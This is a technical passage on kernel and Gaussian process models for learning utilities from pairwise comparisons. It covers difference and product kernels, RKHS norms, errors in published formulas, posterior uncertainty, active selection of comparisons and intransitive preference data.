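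Conversely, if a function h on pairs satisfies the equation, we can fix any reference item r and define f(u) = h(u, r), and then h(u, v) = f(u) − f(v). The equation is therefore equivalent to the existence of a utility. Under Bradley–Terry, the equation means that odds multiply along a chain, which is Good's property.

This model cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, however much data it is trained on. Kernels built from products of item kernels can represent such a cycle.

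### Only the distances between items matter

Different kernels on items can give the same k_D. Adding a(x) + a(y) to k(x, y), for any function a that leaves a valid kernel, does not change k_D. In the formula for k_D, each of a(u), a(u′), a(v) and a(v′) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel.

What remains is the squared distance that the kernel induces between items,

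ρ(x, y) = k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y),

which is also the prior variance of f(x) − f(y). The difference kernel depends on k only through these distances:

k_D((u, u′), (v, v′)) = ½[ρ(u, v′) + ρ(u′, v) − ρ(u, v) − ρ(u′, v′)].

In the worked case, ½(1.978 + 0.787 − 0 − 1.729) gives 0.518 again. According to *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012), two kernels induce the same distances exactly when they differ by a term of the form a(x) + a(y). Two item kernels therefore give the same difference kernel exactly when they differ by such a term.

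*Hypothesis testing using pairwise distances and associated kernels (with Appendix)* (2012) includes an example that fits our three items. For k = exp(−d²/2), the kernel

k(x, y) + 1 − k(x, 0) − k(y, 0)

induces the same distances as k. It is the covariance of f(x) − f(0), so it describes a prior in which item 0 has a utility of exactly zero. Under k, each of the three utilities has a prior variance of 1. Under the new kernel, the variances are 0, 0.787 and 1.978. The two priors disagree about every individual utility and agree about every difference, so comparisons can't favour one over the other.

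A simpler case is adding a constant to the kernel, which many programs do by default. Adding 100 raises the prior variance of each utility from 1 to 101 without changing k_D. If a program tunes that constant by maximising the probability of the observed comparisons, every value gives the same probability, however many comparisons there are.

### The norm of a difference function

To penalise complexity, we need to know how the RKHS norm of h relates to the norm of a utility f that produces it. It is tempting to say that they are equal. The exact result, with H for the RKHS of k and H_D for the RKHS of k_D, has three parts:

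1. H_D consists of the functions h(u, u′) = f(u) − f(u′) with f in H, and no others.
2. The norm of h in H_D is the smallest norm of any utility in H that produces h, and exactly one utility attains it.
3. That utility is the only one in H that produces h if, and only if, H contains no constant function other than zero.

The first two parts are a case of a standard theorem on kernels and feature maps, which *A Convergence Analysis of the Random Feature Method for Linear PDEs* (2026) states in general form. Here the proof is short. If two utilities in H produce the same h, their difference takes the same value at every item, so it is a constant function. If H contains constants, we can write any f in H as f₀ + c, where f₀ is orthogonal to the constant function 1. Then

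‖f‖² = ‖f₀‖² + c²‖1‖²,

which is smallest at c = 0. The norm of h is therefore never larger than the norm of f. The two norms are equal for every f in H only when H contains no nonzero constants.

For the three items at 0, 1 and 3, let f = k(·, 0) − k(·, 1), which takes the values 0.393, −0.393 and −0.124. Its squared norm is 0.787. If these are the only items, the RKHS contains every function on them, including the constants, and the squared norm of the constant 1 is 2.09. The utility f + c produces the same differences as f but has a squared norm of 0.787 + 2.09c². The squared norm of the difference function is the minimum of this expression over c, which is 0.787.

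### Which spaces contain constants

Whether H contains constants depends on both the kernel and the set of items. On a finite set, H contains all functions, including constants, if the matrix of kernel values is invertible, as it is for the squared-exponential kernel. Adding a positive number to a kernel also puts constants into its space, as described in *Compressed Empirical Measures (in finite dimensions)* (2022).

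On an interval, the squared-exponential space contains no nonzero constants. *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problem* (Dette and Zhigljavsky, 2021) extends this known result to many other infinitely smooth kernels that depend only on x − y. Such a kernel is a mixture of waves of different frequencies. Under a technical condition on the mixture, its space contains nonzero constants exactly when the mixture gives positive weight to frequency zero itself.

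Matérn kernels behave differently. By the result of Kanagawa and colleagues on Matérn norms, a function belongs to the space if it and its derivatives have finite total size. A constant function on a bounded interval meets this condition, since its derivatives are zero. For the roughest common Matérn kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|), we can check this by hand on the interval from −1 to 1:

½k(x, −1) + ½k(x, 1) + ½∫k(x, t)dt = 1 for every x in the interval,

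where t runs from −1 to 1. The constant 1 is thus a weighted combination of kernel functions. By the reproducing property, its squared norm is the sum of the weights, ½ + ½ + 1 = 2.

Dette and Zhigljavsky explain the difference through an estimation problem. Suppose we observe an unknown constant plus a random draw from the Gaussian process at every point of an interval. If linear estimates of the constant can have arbitrarily small variance, the constant functions are not in the RKHS. This is the case for the squared-exponential kernel, because the draws are so smooth that their derivatives reveal the constant. With the exponential kernel on the interval from −1 to 1, the variance can't go below ½, which is one over the squared norm of the constant function 1.

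Comparisons still do not reveal the absolute level of utility. If f is in the squared-exponential space on an interval, f + 5 is not, but the two produce identical comparisons. The uniqueness therefore comes entirely from the assumption that the true utility belongs to the space.

That assumption can determine utility differences that the comparisons alone do not. Functions in the squared-exponential space are analytic, so their values on any short interval determine them everywhere. Suppose raters compare items between 0 and 1 with each other, and items between 5 and 6 with each other, but never across the two groups. In the four-item example, such data left the difference between the groups free. Here, exact knowledge of the differences within one group would determine all the others. A finite sample supports almost none of this extrapolation, and few people would want to rely on it.

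Whether a space contains the constant functions also matters less in practice than the theorem suggests. On the interval from −1 to 1, the squared-exponential space with k = exp(−d²/2) contains a function that stays within 2.2% of the constant 1 and has a squared norm of 1.77. Its norm is therefore about the same as that of the exact constant 1 in the exponential kernel's space.

### A published version of the result

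Pásztor and colleagues claim in Proposition 4 that f belongs to H if and only if h belongs to H_D, and that their norms are equal. They assume that every eigenfunction of k has mean zero over the set of items, where the eigenfunctions are the functions φᵢ in the expansion k(x, y) = Σλᵢφᵢ(x)φᵢ(y), with positive weights λᵢ. This assumption is sufficient for equal norms because every function in H then has mean zero, so H contains no nonzero constant. Even then, the "if" half holds only up to a constant, since for any f in H, f + 5 produces the same h but does not belong to H.

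Matérn kernels cannot satisfy the assumption, contrary to a remark after the proposition. Pásztor and colleagues write there that the assumption holds automatically for translation-invariant kernels on symmetric domains, and they name Matérn kernels as an example. If every eigenfunction had mean zero, integrating the expansion over x would give ∫k(x, y)dx = 0 for every y. But Matérn and squared-exponential kernels are positive everywhere, so the integral is positive. For the exponential kernel on the interval from −1 to 1, it is 1.26 at y = 0.

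In their proof, they explain the remark by stating that the eigenfunctions of such kernels form a sine basis. On a circle the eigenfunctions are sines and cosines, but for a positive kernel they include the cosine of frequency zero, which is a constant.

The table compares the assumption with the conclusion in several cases.

| Kernel and items | Eigenfunctions all have mean zero? | Norms of f and h always equal? |
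|---|---|---|
| cos(x − y), interval from −π to π | yes | yes |
| Squared-exponential, any bounded interval | no | yes |
| Matérn, any bounded interval | no | no |
| Squared-exponential or Matérn, finitely many items | no | no |
| Any kernel plus a positive constant | no | no |

The equality is true for the squared-exponential kernel on an interval, but for a different reason from the one given. It is false for Matérn kernels. The simplest counterexample is the constant utility f = 1, which has a squared norm of 2 under the exponential kernel above but produces the difference function h = 0.

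Later papers repeat the equality without the assumption. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) cites it for a general kernel and also states, based on the same proof, that the eigenvalues of k_D are exactly twice those of k. In general, the eigenvalues of k_D are twice those of the centred kernel, which is k with the constant direction removed. Each eigenvalue of the centred kernel lies between two neighbouring eigenvalues of k, so the two sequences shrink at the same rate, and Kayal and colleagues need only the rate.

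*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) also cites the equality, and one of its experiments shows how far apart the two norms can be. The experiment uses 30 evenly spaced items between −5 and 5, a Matérn kernel with a length-scale of 0.1, and the Ackley function, a standard bumpy test function, as the utility. On these items, the squared norm is about 2,700 for the Ackley function but about 400 for its difference function. Most of the larger number comes from the Ackley function's average level, which doesn't affect comparisons.

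The error does not invalidate the confidence bounds of Pásztor and colleagues, which require only that the norm of h be at most some number B. Pásztor and colleagues assume that the norm of f is at most B, and the norm of h is never larger than that of f, so this step needs no condition on the eigenfunctions. In the Ackley example, a bound based on f would be valid but wider than necessary.

### The logistic fit and its penalty

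To fit the model with the Bradley–Terry link, write each comparison as zᵢ = (winner, loser) and choose the h in H_D that minimises

Σ log(1 + exp(−h(zᵢ))) + (λ/2)‖h‖².

We could instead search over utilities f in H and penalise ‖f‖². This gives the same utility differences for any kernel, with or without the zero-mean assumption, because the penalty selects the utility with the smallest norm among those that produce a given h.

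By the representer theorem, the solution has the form h = Σαⱼk_D(·, zⱼ). If K is the table of k_D values among the n observed pairs, then the value of h at the i-th pair is (Kα)ᵢ, and ‖h‖² = αᵀKα. The problem is now to find n numbers that minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−(Kα)ᵢ)) + (λ/2)αᵀKα.

The fitted utility is f(x) = Σαⱼ[k(x, winnerⱼ) − k(x, loserⱼ)], so each comparison adds a bump at the winner and subtracts one at the loser. Setting the derivative to zero gives a solution in which αᵢ is 1/λ times the fitted probability of the opposite result in comparison i, so the results with the lowest fitted probability get the largest weights. If K is singular, other values of α may fit equally well, but they all give the same h.

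Suppose item 0 has beaten item 1 once and item 3 once, and λ = 1. The solution is α = (0.386, 0.308), which gives utility differences of 0.46 between items 0 and 1 and 0.81 between items 0 and 3. The difference between items 1 and 3 is therefore 0.35, so the model predicts that item 1 would beat item 3 about 59% of the time, although nobody has compared them. With a separate utility for each item and independent priors of equal variance, the prediction would be 50%, because each has lost once to item 0. The extra nine percentage points come from the kernel, under which item 1 is similar to item 0.

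The fitted utilities are 0.46, −0.01 and −0.35. The alternative kernel that fixes item 0 at zero would give 0, −0.46 and −0.81, with the same differences between items.

Pásztor and colleagues print the penalty as (λ/2)‖α‖², the sum of squares of the coefficients, instead of (λ/2)αᵀKα. Kayal and colleagues do the same. Ben Yahmed and colleagues give the correct penalty in terms of features, where the squared norm of h is the sum of squares of the feature weights, but also switch to ‖α‖² in the kernel version. The two penalties agree for every α only if K is the identity matrix, so a program that follows the printed formula generally fits a different model.

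A single comparison with λ = 1 shows the effect. Under the exact penalty, one win of item 0 over item 1 gives a utility difference of 0.33, and one win of item 0 over item 3 gives 0.67. The printed penalty gives 0.27 and 1.03, so it shrinks differences between similar items too much and differences between dissimilar items too little. The choice of norm is also central to *Representer Theorems for Metric and Preference Learning* (Morteza, 2025), which studies a related problem where the learner estimates a measure of distance along with the preferences. Its representer theorem follows from penalising the norm inherent in the task's structure.

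With the exact penalty and λ = 1, the values of the fitted h at the observed pairs are also the most probable set of utility differences under a Gaussian process prior with covariance k_D.

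## Preferred room temperature: posterior uncertainty about a utility difference

In their tutorial, Benavoli and Azzimonti invent a person, Alice, who likes one temperature for exercise, another for work and a third for relaxing. Her utility therefore has three local peaks between 10 and 25 °C. Since they know her true utility, they can check what a Gaussian process learns from her choices. Her options are the 16 whole-number temperatures in that range, which form 120 pairs.

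Benavoli and Azzimonti first fitted the model to 19 of Alice's choices, all consistent with her utility. The prior has mean zero and a squared-exponential kernel with variance 1 and a length-scale of 1.5 degrees. Without errors in the choices, each one is a strict constraint, such as u(20) > u(14), and the posterior is the prior restricted to utilities that satisfy all 19. They drew 60,000 samples from the posterior to infer whether Alice prefers 20 degrees to 18.

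After 19 choices, the 95% band around the estimated utility is wide, and the posterior for u(20) − u(18) covers both positive and negative values. After 40 choices, the band is narrower, and the model correctly assigns a probability close to 1 that Alice prefers 20 degrees to 18. Neither dataset contains the pair (18, 20).

In the smaller dataset, none of the 19 pairs includes 17 or 18 degrees, and Alice compared 11 and 16 only with each other, so the comparison graph has four disconnected parts. A model with a separate utility for each temperature would therefore learn nothing about u(20) − u(18). The Gaussian process learns a little, because its kernel gives the utilities at 18 and 19 degrees a prior correlation of 0.80, and Alice preferred 19 to four other temperatures.

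Benavoli and Azzimonti repeated the exercise with noisy answers. Two of the 19 choices were now wrong, as Alice picked 15 degrees over 19 degrees in one and 21 degrees over 19 degrees in the other. The model allowed for errors, and the result was much the same, inconclusive after 19 choices and nearly certain after 40.

### The model of Chu and Ghahramani

The noisy version of this model goes back to Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*. The utilities f of the n distinct items have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, whose entries are kernel values. Each answer follows Thurstone's model,

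P(v beats u) = Φ((f(v) − f(u)) / (√2 σ)),

where σ² is the variance of the error in each item's perceived utility. The posterior is proportional to the prior times one such factor for each comparison.

This posterior is not Gaussian, so Chu and Ghahramani approximated it with Laplace's method. They first find its peak by minimising

−Σₖ ln Φ(zₖ) + ½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f,

where zₖ is the winner's utility minus the loser's in comparison k, divided by √2 σ. The function is convex, so a standard numerical search finds the minimum. They then replace the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the peak and with the same curvature there. Its covariance is (Σ⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹, where Λ is the curvature of the first term.

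Λ is a weighted graph Laplacian, like the matrix for the four items, so the comparisons add precision only to utility differences. (Laplace's method and the graph Laplacian share only a name.)

Chu and Ghahramani choose the kernel width and noise level that maximise the evidence, which is the probability of the observed choices averaged over the prior. They tested the method on five datasets, with 100 to 1,000 training pairs and 20 random selections of pairs for each. It predicted the wrong winner in 12% to 18% of test pairs, significantly less often than a support-vector method on three of the datasets. These tests did not measure whether the model's probabilities or margins of error were accurate.

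Computing time depends mainly on the number of distinct items and hardly at all on the number of comparisons. *DT-PBO* (2025) describes Gaussian processes as the standard model for finding a person's favourite option through comparisons, though it proposes decision trees as a more interpretable alternative.

### The variance of a difference

For a new pair (x, x′), Chu and Ghahramani predict

P(x beats x′) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(x′)) / σ*), with σ*² = 2σ² + Var[f(x) − f(x′)],

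where μ is the posterior mean. The term 2σ² is noise in the answer, and the other term is uncertainty about the utility:

Var[f(x) − f(x′)] = Var f(x) + Var f(x′) − 2 Cov(f(x), f(x′)).

A plot of the estimated utility with a 95% band leaves out the covariance, so we can't tell from it whether the model can separate two temperatures. The individual error bars of the four items have the same limitation. Benavoli and Azzimonti therefore plot the posterior of u(20) − u(18) separately.

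The covariance can largely determine the uncertainty about a utility difference, as the items at 0, 1 and 3 show. Suppose a person has preferred item 0 to item 1 once, and we use the Bradley–Terry link with k = exp(−d²/2). If we add 100 to every value of the kernel, Laplace's method gives the following posteriors.

| | Kernel k | Kernel k + 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Var f(0) | 0.97 | 100.97 |
| Var f(1) | 0.97 | 100.97 |
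| Cov(f(0), f(1)) | 0.64 | 100.64 |
| Var[f(0) − f(1)] | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Probability that item 0 wins the next comparison | 57% | 57% |

The added constant cancels from every difference, so the comparison does not reduce the extra variance of 100. With the larger kernel, a plot of individual utilities would have error bars of about ±20, but every predicted preference would be unchanged. Even with the original kernel, ignoring the covariance would give the difference a variance of 1.94, about three times too high.

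### Uncertainty about the utility and noise in the answer

The 57% in the table comes from averaging over the posterior. The most probable utility difference between items 0 and 1 is 0.33, which on its own would give a choice probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.33)), or 58%. But the difference is uncertain, with a variance of 0.66, so we average the logistic function over a Gaussian with that mean and variance:

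P(0 beats 1) = ∫ F(d) N(d; 0.33, 0.66) dd ≈ 0.57.

Averaging moves the prediction towards 50% because F flattens out at high values. If the utility difference is larger than expected, the probability rises by less than it would fall if the difference were smaller than expected by the same amount. The shift towards 50% is small here, but it grows with the variance.

The posterior also gives a 66% probability that item 0 has the higher utility, which is the share of the Gaussian above zero. The probability that item 0 wins the next comparison is lower because people sometimes pick the option they value less.

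| Pair | Mean of the difference | Variance | First item has higher utility | First item wins next comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 66% | 57% |
| 0 and 3 | 0.22 | 1.92 | 56% | 54% |
| 1 and 3 | −0.11 | 1.71 | 47% | 48% |

More comparisons reduce the uncertainty about the utility but not the noise. If two items have exactly the same utility, the model will still predict 50% after a million comparisons. It also predicts 50% for two items that nobody has compared with anything. The predicted probability alone therefore does not distinguish a known tie from a lack of data, which matters when choosing the next comparison.

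### Why the posterior is skewed

A win is strong evidence that the winner is not far worse than the loser, but weak evidence of how much better it is. The likelihood Φ(d) approaches 0 for large negative utility differences d and 1 for large positive ones, so multiplying a symmetric prior by Φ(d) removes most of its density at large negative d and leaves it almost unchanged at large positive d.

With Thurstone's link, the posterior over the utility difference after one comparison is exactly skew-Gaussian. The person picks one option over the other when the perceived difference, which is the true difference plus Gaussian noise, is positive. The true and perceived differences are jointly Gaussian under the prior, so the posterior is the distribution of one Gaussian variable given that a correlated one is positive. With m comparisons, it is conditioned on m perceived differences all being positive.

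Sampling from this posterior requires drawing only an ordinary Gaussian vector and one truncated to positive values. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020), in *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems*, draw the truncated vector with a method that never rejects a sample, and they can reuse the samples for any new item.

The effect of the skewness depends on the prior variance relative to the noise. For the pair (0, 1) above, the exact posterior has mean 0.34 and variance 0.67, Laplace's method gives 0.33 and 0.66, and both give a predicted probability of 57%. The approximation is far worse when the prior allows large differences. Suppose two unrelated items each have prior variance 50, and the noise in a comparison has variance 1. After a single win under Thurstone's link, the results are as follows.

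| Method | Mean of the difference | 95% interval | Winner has higher utility | Winner wins again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact skew-Gaussian | 7.9 | −0.2 to 22.4 | 97% | 96% |
| Expectation propagation | 7.9 | −4.0 to 19.9 | 90% | 90% |
| Laplace | 2.4 | −5.2 to 9.9 | 73% | 72% |

Expectation propagation also uses a Gaussian, but it chooses the mean and variance by matching moments. With only one comparison it gets both exactly right, and its errors come from approximating a skewed distribution with a symmetric one. Laplace's method fits its Gaussian at the peak, which lies close to zero, far from most of the probability.

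Benavoli and colleagues found similar errors with more data. They fitted 45 preferences among 25 points, with a prior variance of 50 and the same kernel settings for all three methods. The exact posterior was strongly skewed, and neither Gaussian approximation matched it. In another example, with numerical measurements and 30 preferences, Laplace's method heavily underestimated the mean and range of the posterior, and expectation propagation used a large variance to cover the skewed side. All three methods agreed in the region with numerical measurements, where the posterior is symmetric.

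These are only one-dimensional illustrations, but the pattern is familiar from classification. *Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (2020) shows that Laplace's method locates the peak correctly but puts too much probability on one side of zero, and gives this as the reason expectation propagation is usually preferred. Gaussian approximations are still the most widely used approach for finding a favourite option from comparisons, according to *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2023). DT-PBO uses Laplace's method because it is computationally simple.

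The "exact" results are exact only for given kernel settings. Benavoli and Azzimonti choose those settings using a Laplace approximation to the evidence, because the exact evidence is an integral with as many dimensions as there are comparisons.

### Choosing the next comparison

Suppose we can ask Alice one more question. Chu and Ghahramani suggested choosing the comparison expected to reduce the entropy of the posterior the most, and left this for future work. Calculating this reduction directly requires a new posterior for each possible answer to each question, or 240 posteriors for the 120 pairs of temperatures. The entropy of an infinite-dimensional function is also poorly defined.

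Houlsby and colleagues avoided both problems by turning the calculation around. The expected reduction in entropy is the mutual information between the utility and the answer. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals

H[answer | data] − E[ H[answer | f] ],

where H is entropy and the expectation is over the current posterior for f. The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain on average if we knew the utility, which is the noise. The difference is large when plausible utilities make confident but conflicting predictions. Houlsby and colleagues therefore call the rule Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD.

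For a Gaussian posterior and Thurstone's link, the rule has a nearly exact formula. If the difference has posterior mean m and variance s², in units where the noise in a comparison has variance 1, the expected information in bits is approximately

h(Φ(m/√(s² + 1))) − C exp(−m²/(2(s² + C²))) / √(s² + C²),

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probability p, and C = √(π ln 2 / 2) ≈ 1.04. When m = 0, the first term is 1 whatever the variance, and the information rises from 0 for a known tie towards 1 bit as s² grows.

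In the three-item example with the Bradley–Terry link, numerical integration gives an expected information gain of 0.10 bits for comparing items 0 and 1 again, 0.21 for items 0 and 3, and 0.20 for items 1 and 3. BALD therefore chooses items 0 and 3. A simpler rule, choosing the pair whose predicted probability is closest to 50%, would select items 1 and 3. The two choices are almost equally good here, but if two items were already known to be tied, the simpler rule would keep selecting that pair and gain no information.

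Houlsby and colleagues saw the simpler rule fail in this way on an artificial classification problem with a cluster of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. The two rules are identical when answers have no noise, and they performed about equally well on many real datasets. On three preference datasets, the model learned faster from pairs chosen by BALD than from random pairs. BALD sometimes did badly on the first few questions, perhaps because the kernel settings were fixed in advance. Houlsby and colleagues suggest asking a few random questions first and then fitting the settings.

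The quality of the posterior approximation also affects which question is chosen. On a cancer classification dataset, Houlsby and colleagues compared the information from the chosen question with the maximum available from any question. Questions chosen with expectation propagation fell 7.5% short of that maximum, and those chosen with Laplace's method fell 41.6% short.

BALD selects comparisons for learning the whole utility function, which is wasteful if Alice only wants to find her favourite temperature. It may select a comparison between 11 and 24 degrees even when she clearly likes neither. For this narrower goal, *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) develops a rule that values a comparison by how much the answer is expected to improve the final recommendation.

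### How the intervals depend on the kernel

When data are scarce, the kernel's length-scale largely determines the width of the intervals. The table shows the Laplace posterior for f(0) − f(1) after one win for item 0 under Bradley–Terry, with k = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)) and three values of ℓ.

| Length-scale ℓ | Mean of the difference | 95% interval | Item 0 has higher utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | −1.57 to 2.79 | 71% |
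| 1 | 0.33 | −1.26 to 1.92 | 66% |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.58 to 0.69 | 56% |

The interval in the last row is narrow because of the length-scale, not because there is more evidence. A length-scale of 3 assumes that items 0 and 1 have similar utilities, so it rules out large differences before anyone answers a question. It also makes the model less confident about which item is better.

We cannot choose between the rows from this single answer. By symmetry, the prior probability that item 0 beats item 1 is one half for every length-scale, so all three have the same evidence. The evidence can differ only after further comparisons, and a dataset as small as Alice's 19 choices may not separate the candidates clearly. Benavoli and Azzimonti fix the length-scale at 1.5 in their first example. Intervals calculated at a single setting leave out uncertainty about the setting. Averaging over many settings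 is one way to include it, but Chu and Ghahramani considered this and judged that it might take too much computation.

Direct comparisons eventually outweigh the kernel. If item 0 wins 70 of 100 comparisons with item 1, the estimated difference is 0.82 with ℓ = 0.5 and 0.60 with ℓ = 3, and both approach ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85 if the win rate stays at 70% as the number of comparisons grows. But this happens only for differences that the comparison graph determines. Even if Alice answered the same 19 questions any number of times, u(20) − u(18) would still depend on the kernel, because none of those questions involves 18 degrees.

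The prior variance matters as well as the length-scale, but only relative to the noise, which sets the unit of utility. Perfectly consistent choices have no noise, so Benavoli and Azzimonti set the variance to 1. The vertical scale of Alice's first utility plot, including the width of its band, is therefore a convention.

Intervals can also be too narrow because the noise model is wrong. In another version of the example, draughts in the house shift Alice's perceived utility of each temperature by a random amount that stays the same in every comparison. Benavoli and Azzimonti generated 80 comparisons this way and fitted a model that assumes fresh noise in each answer. The estimate included the shifts as if they were real features of her utility, and its intervals were clearly too narrow. If a draught makes 20 degrees feel worse, all the comparisons with 20 degrees share the same error, so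 they are not independent evidence.

A model with one unknown shift per temperature gave a better estimate and wider intervals. But even unlimited comparisons of this kind could reveal only the sum of utility and shift. The model separates the two by assuming that utility varies smoothly with temperature and that the shifts do not.

A 95% posterior interval is guaranteed to contain the true utility difference 95% of the time only on average over utilities drawn from the prior, and only if the answers follow the assumed noise model. Non-Bayesian confidence bounds assume a limit on the norm of the utility instead of a prior.

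## Animal contests and football results: data that no utility function fits

Three raters rank three answers from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) uses this example of a preference cycle. A utility for the whole group would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible for any link function.

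More data from the same raters would only confirm the problem. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons must add up to zero. Here the three log-odds are each ln 2, or about 0.69, so they add up to 2.08. If raters compare each pair equally often, the closest Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair.

### The product kernel

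To represent a cycle, a model needs a function h on pairs that is antisymmetric but need not be a utility difference. Suppose we score each answer on accuracy (a) and politeness (p), relative to the average, and define

h(u, v) = a(u)p(v) − p(u)a(v).

If A has the scores (1, 0), B has (−0.5, 0.87) and C has (−0.5, −0.87), then h(A, B), h(B, C) and h(C, A) all equal 0.87. With the logistic link, each answer then beats the next one in the cycle 70% of the time.

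The product kernel does this with all the features of an item kernel k at once. It represents a pair by every product of a feature of one item with a feature of the other, minus the same product with the items swapped. Up to a factor of 2, the inner product of the lists for two pairs (x, y) and (z, w) is

k_P((x, y), (z, w)) = k(x, z)k(y, w) − k(x, w)k(y, z).

Tapio Pahikkala and colleagues introduced this kernel in 2010 to model intransitive relations. *A kernel-based framework for learning graded relations from data* (Waegeman, Pahikkala and colleagues, 2011) developed its theory, and *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau, González and Sejdinovic, 2022) used it as the covariance of a Gaussian process.

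For the items at 0, 1 and 3 with k = exp(−d²/2), the table of covariances is as follows.

| | h(0, 1) | h(1, 3) | h(0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h(0, 1) | 0.632 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| h(1, 3) | 0.071 | 0.982 | 0.605 |
| h(0, 3) | 0.129 | 0.605 | 1.000 |

Under the difference kernel, the last number in each row was the sum of the other two, which ruled out cycles. The table now has rank 3, so this constraint no longer holds and the three win probabilities can take any values.

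The drawback is that each comparison is less informative about the others. The correlation between h(0, 1) and h(0, 3) falls from 0.41 under the difference kernel to 0.16. For items that the item kernel treats as unrelated, it falls from one half to zero. In that case, a chameleon's wins over ten unrelated rivals would not raise its predicted chance of beating an eleventh.

### What universality guarantees

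An item kernel is universal if functions in its RKHS can approximate any continuous function of one item as closely as we like. The squared-exponential kernel is universal on any closed and bounded set. Waegeman and colleagues proved that if k is universal, the functions generated by k_P can approximate any continuous antisymmetric function of two items, with an error at every pair below any positive bound we choose.

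The proof uses the fact that sums of products g(u)q(u′) can approximate any continuous function of two items, including the target t. Let s be such an approximation, with an error of at most ε everywhere. Its antisymmetric part, ½[s(u, u′) − s(u′, u)], belongs to the RKHS of k_P. This part also has an error of at most ε, because t equals ½[t(u, u′) − t(u′, u)]. Chau and colleagues extended the theorem to unbounded sets of items, for functions that approach zero at infinity.

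This guarantee concerns what the model could represent with ideal data. Waegeman and colleagues point out that it doesn't establish how likely a training sample is to determine the right function, or that the product kernel is the best choice for every problem.

### Is the product-kernel space simply larger?

Chau and colleagues call the product-kernel space "clearly more expressive" than the difference-kernel space, which suggests that it contains all the utility differences and more. As before, whether it does depends on the constant functions.

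Suppose the product-kernel space contains h(u, v) = f(u) − f(v) for some nonconstant utility f. For each fixed v, the function h(·, v) = f(·) − f(v) belongs to the item RKHS. If two items v and v′ have different utilities, subtracting f(·) − f(v′) from f(·) − f(v) gives a nonzero constant, which must also belong to the item RKHS. The product-kernel space therefore contains nonzero utility differences only if the item RKHS contains nonzero constants, and in that case it contains the difference function of every f in the item RKHS.

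The function space of a squared-exponential kernel on an interval contains no nonzero constants, so the two spaces share only the zero function. The product kernel can still approximate any continuous utility difference. Lei and Shi (2023), in *Pairwise Ranking with Gaussian Kernels*, prove rates at which rankings learned with this kernel approach the best possible ones.

But the approximation can carry a large penalty under the product kernel. When the constant function 1 is in the item RKHS and f is orthogonal to it, the squared norm of the difference function is ‖f‖² under the difference kernel and ‖f‖²‖1‖² under the product kernel. For f = k(·, 0) − k(·, 1) on the three items, the penalty rises from 0.79 to 1.65. On an interval 100 length-scales wide, a nearly constant function has a squared norm of about 40, so the product kernel penalises an ordinary utility roughly 40 times as heavily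 as the difference kernel does.

The remedy is to add a constant c > 0 to the item kernel. Expanding the products gives

(k(x, z) + c)(k(y, w) + c) − (k(x, w) + c)(k(y, z) + c) = k_P + c·k_D,

where k_D is the difference kernel. The new prior is a sum of two independent parts, a utility difference and a general antisymmetric function, and c sets the weight of the utility. With c = 1, the correlation between h(0, 1) and h(0, 3) recovers from 0.16 to 0.31. Unlike a constant added under the difference kernel, c changes the predictions, so comparisons can help us choose it.

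### Lizards, football teams and citations

Chau and colleagues compared the two kernels on four datasets, using the same squared-exponential item kernel for both. They also tried logistic regression on the features of both items. They split each dataset at random 20 times, training on 70% of the comparisons and predicting the other 30%. The table gives the average share of correct predictions.

| Data | Items | Comparisons | Product kernel | Difference kernel | Logistic regression |
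|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fights between dwarf chameleons | 35 | 104 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Fights between flat lizards | 77 | 100 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| American football, 19 seasons | 32 | 213 per season | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Citations between computer-science papers | 1,025 | 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The product kernel beat the difference kernel every time, though not significantly for the flat lizards. Chau and colleagues conclude that the results support the conjecture that real preference data are often inconsistent with any single ranking.

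It is hard to draw that conclusion from this table, because logistic regression is also a utility model. Chau and colleagues trained it on every comparison in both orders. The fit must then give each feature opposite weights for the two items, so the log-odds equal w·x − w·x′, the difference of two linear utilities. The best predictions for football therefore came from a utility model. For the chameleons, a utility model predicted 71% of fights correctly. The difference kernel's 51%, barely better than guessing, therefore probably reflects a poor fit rather than a lack of order among the chameleons.

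The product kernel beats the better of the two utility models by 7 percentage points on the chameleon data, 3 on the flat lizards and 8 on the citations, but trails it by 6 on football. The animal datasets are small. With 31 chameleon fights in the test set, a 7-point lead amounts to about two fights. The significance tests overstate the evidence because they compare results across 20 splits of the same 104 fights.

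*Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (Hu, Chau and colleagues, 2022) fits the chameleon data again with a different method. It reports the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The product kernel scored 0.92 and the utility model 0.80. This is better evidence for some non-additive structure, and it confirms that a utility does far better than chance. But each test set held only a tenth of the 106 fights, and there were only five runs, so the gap is still uncertain.

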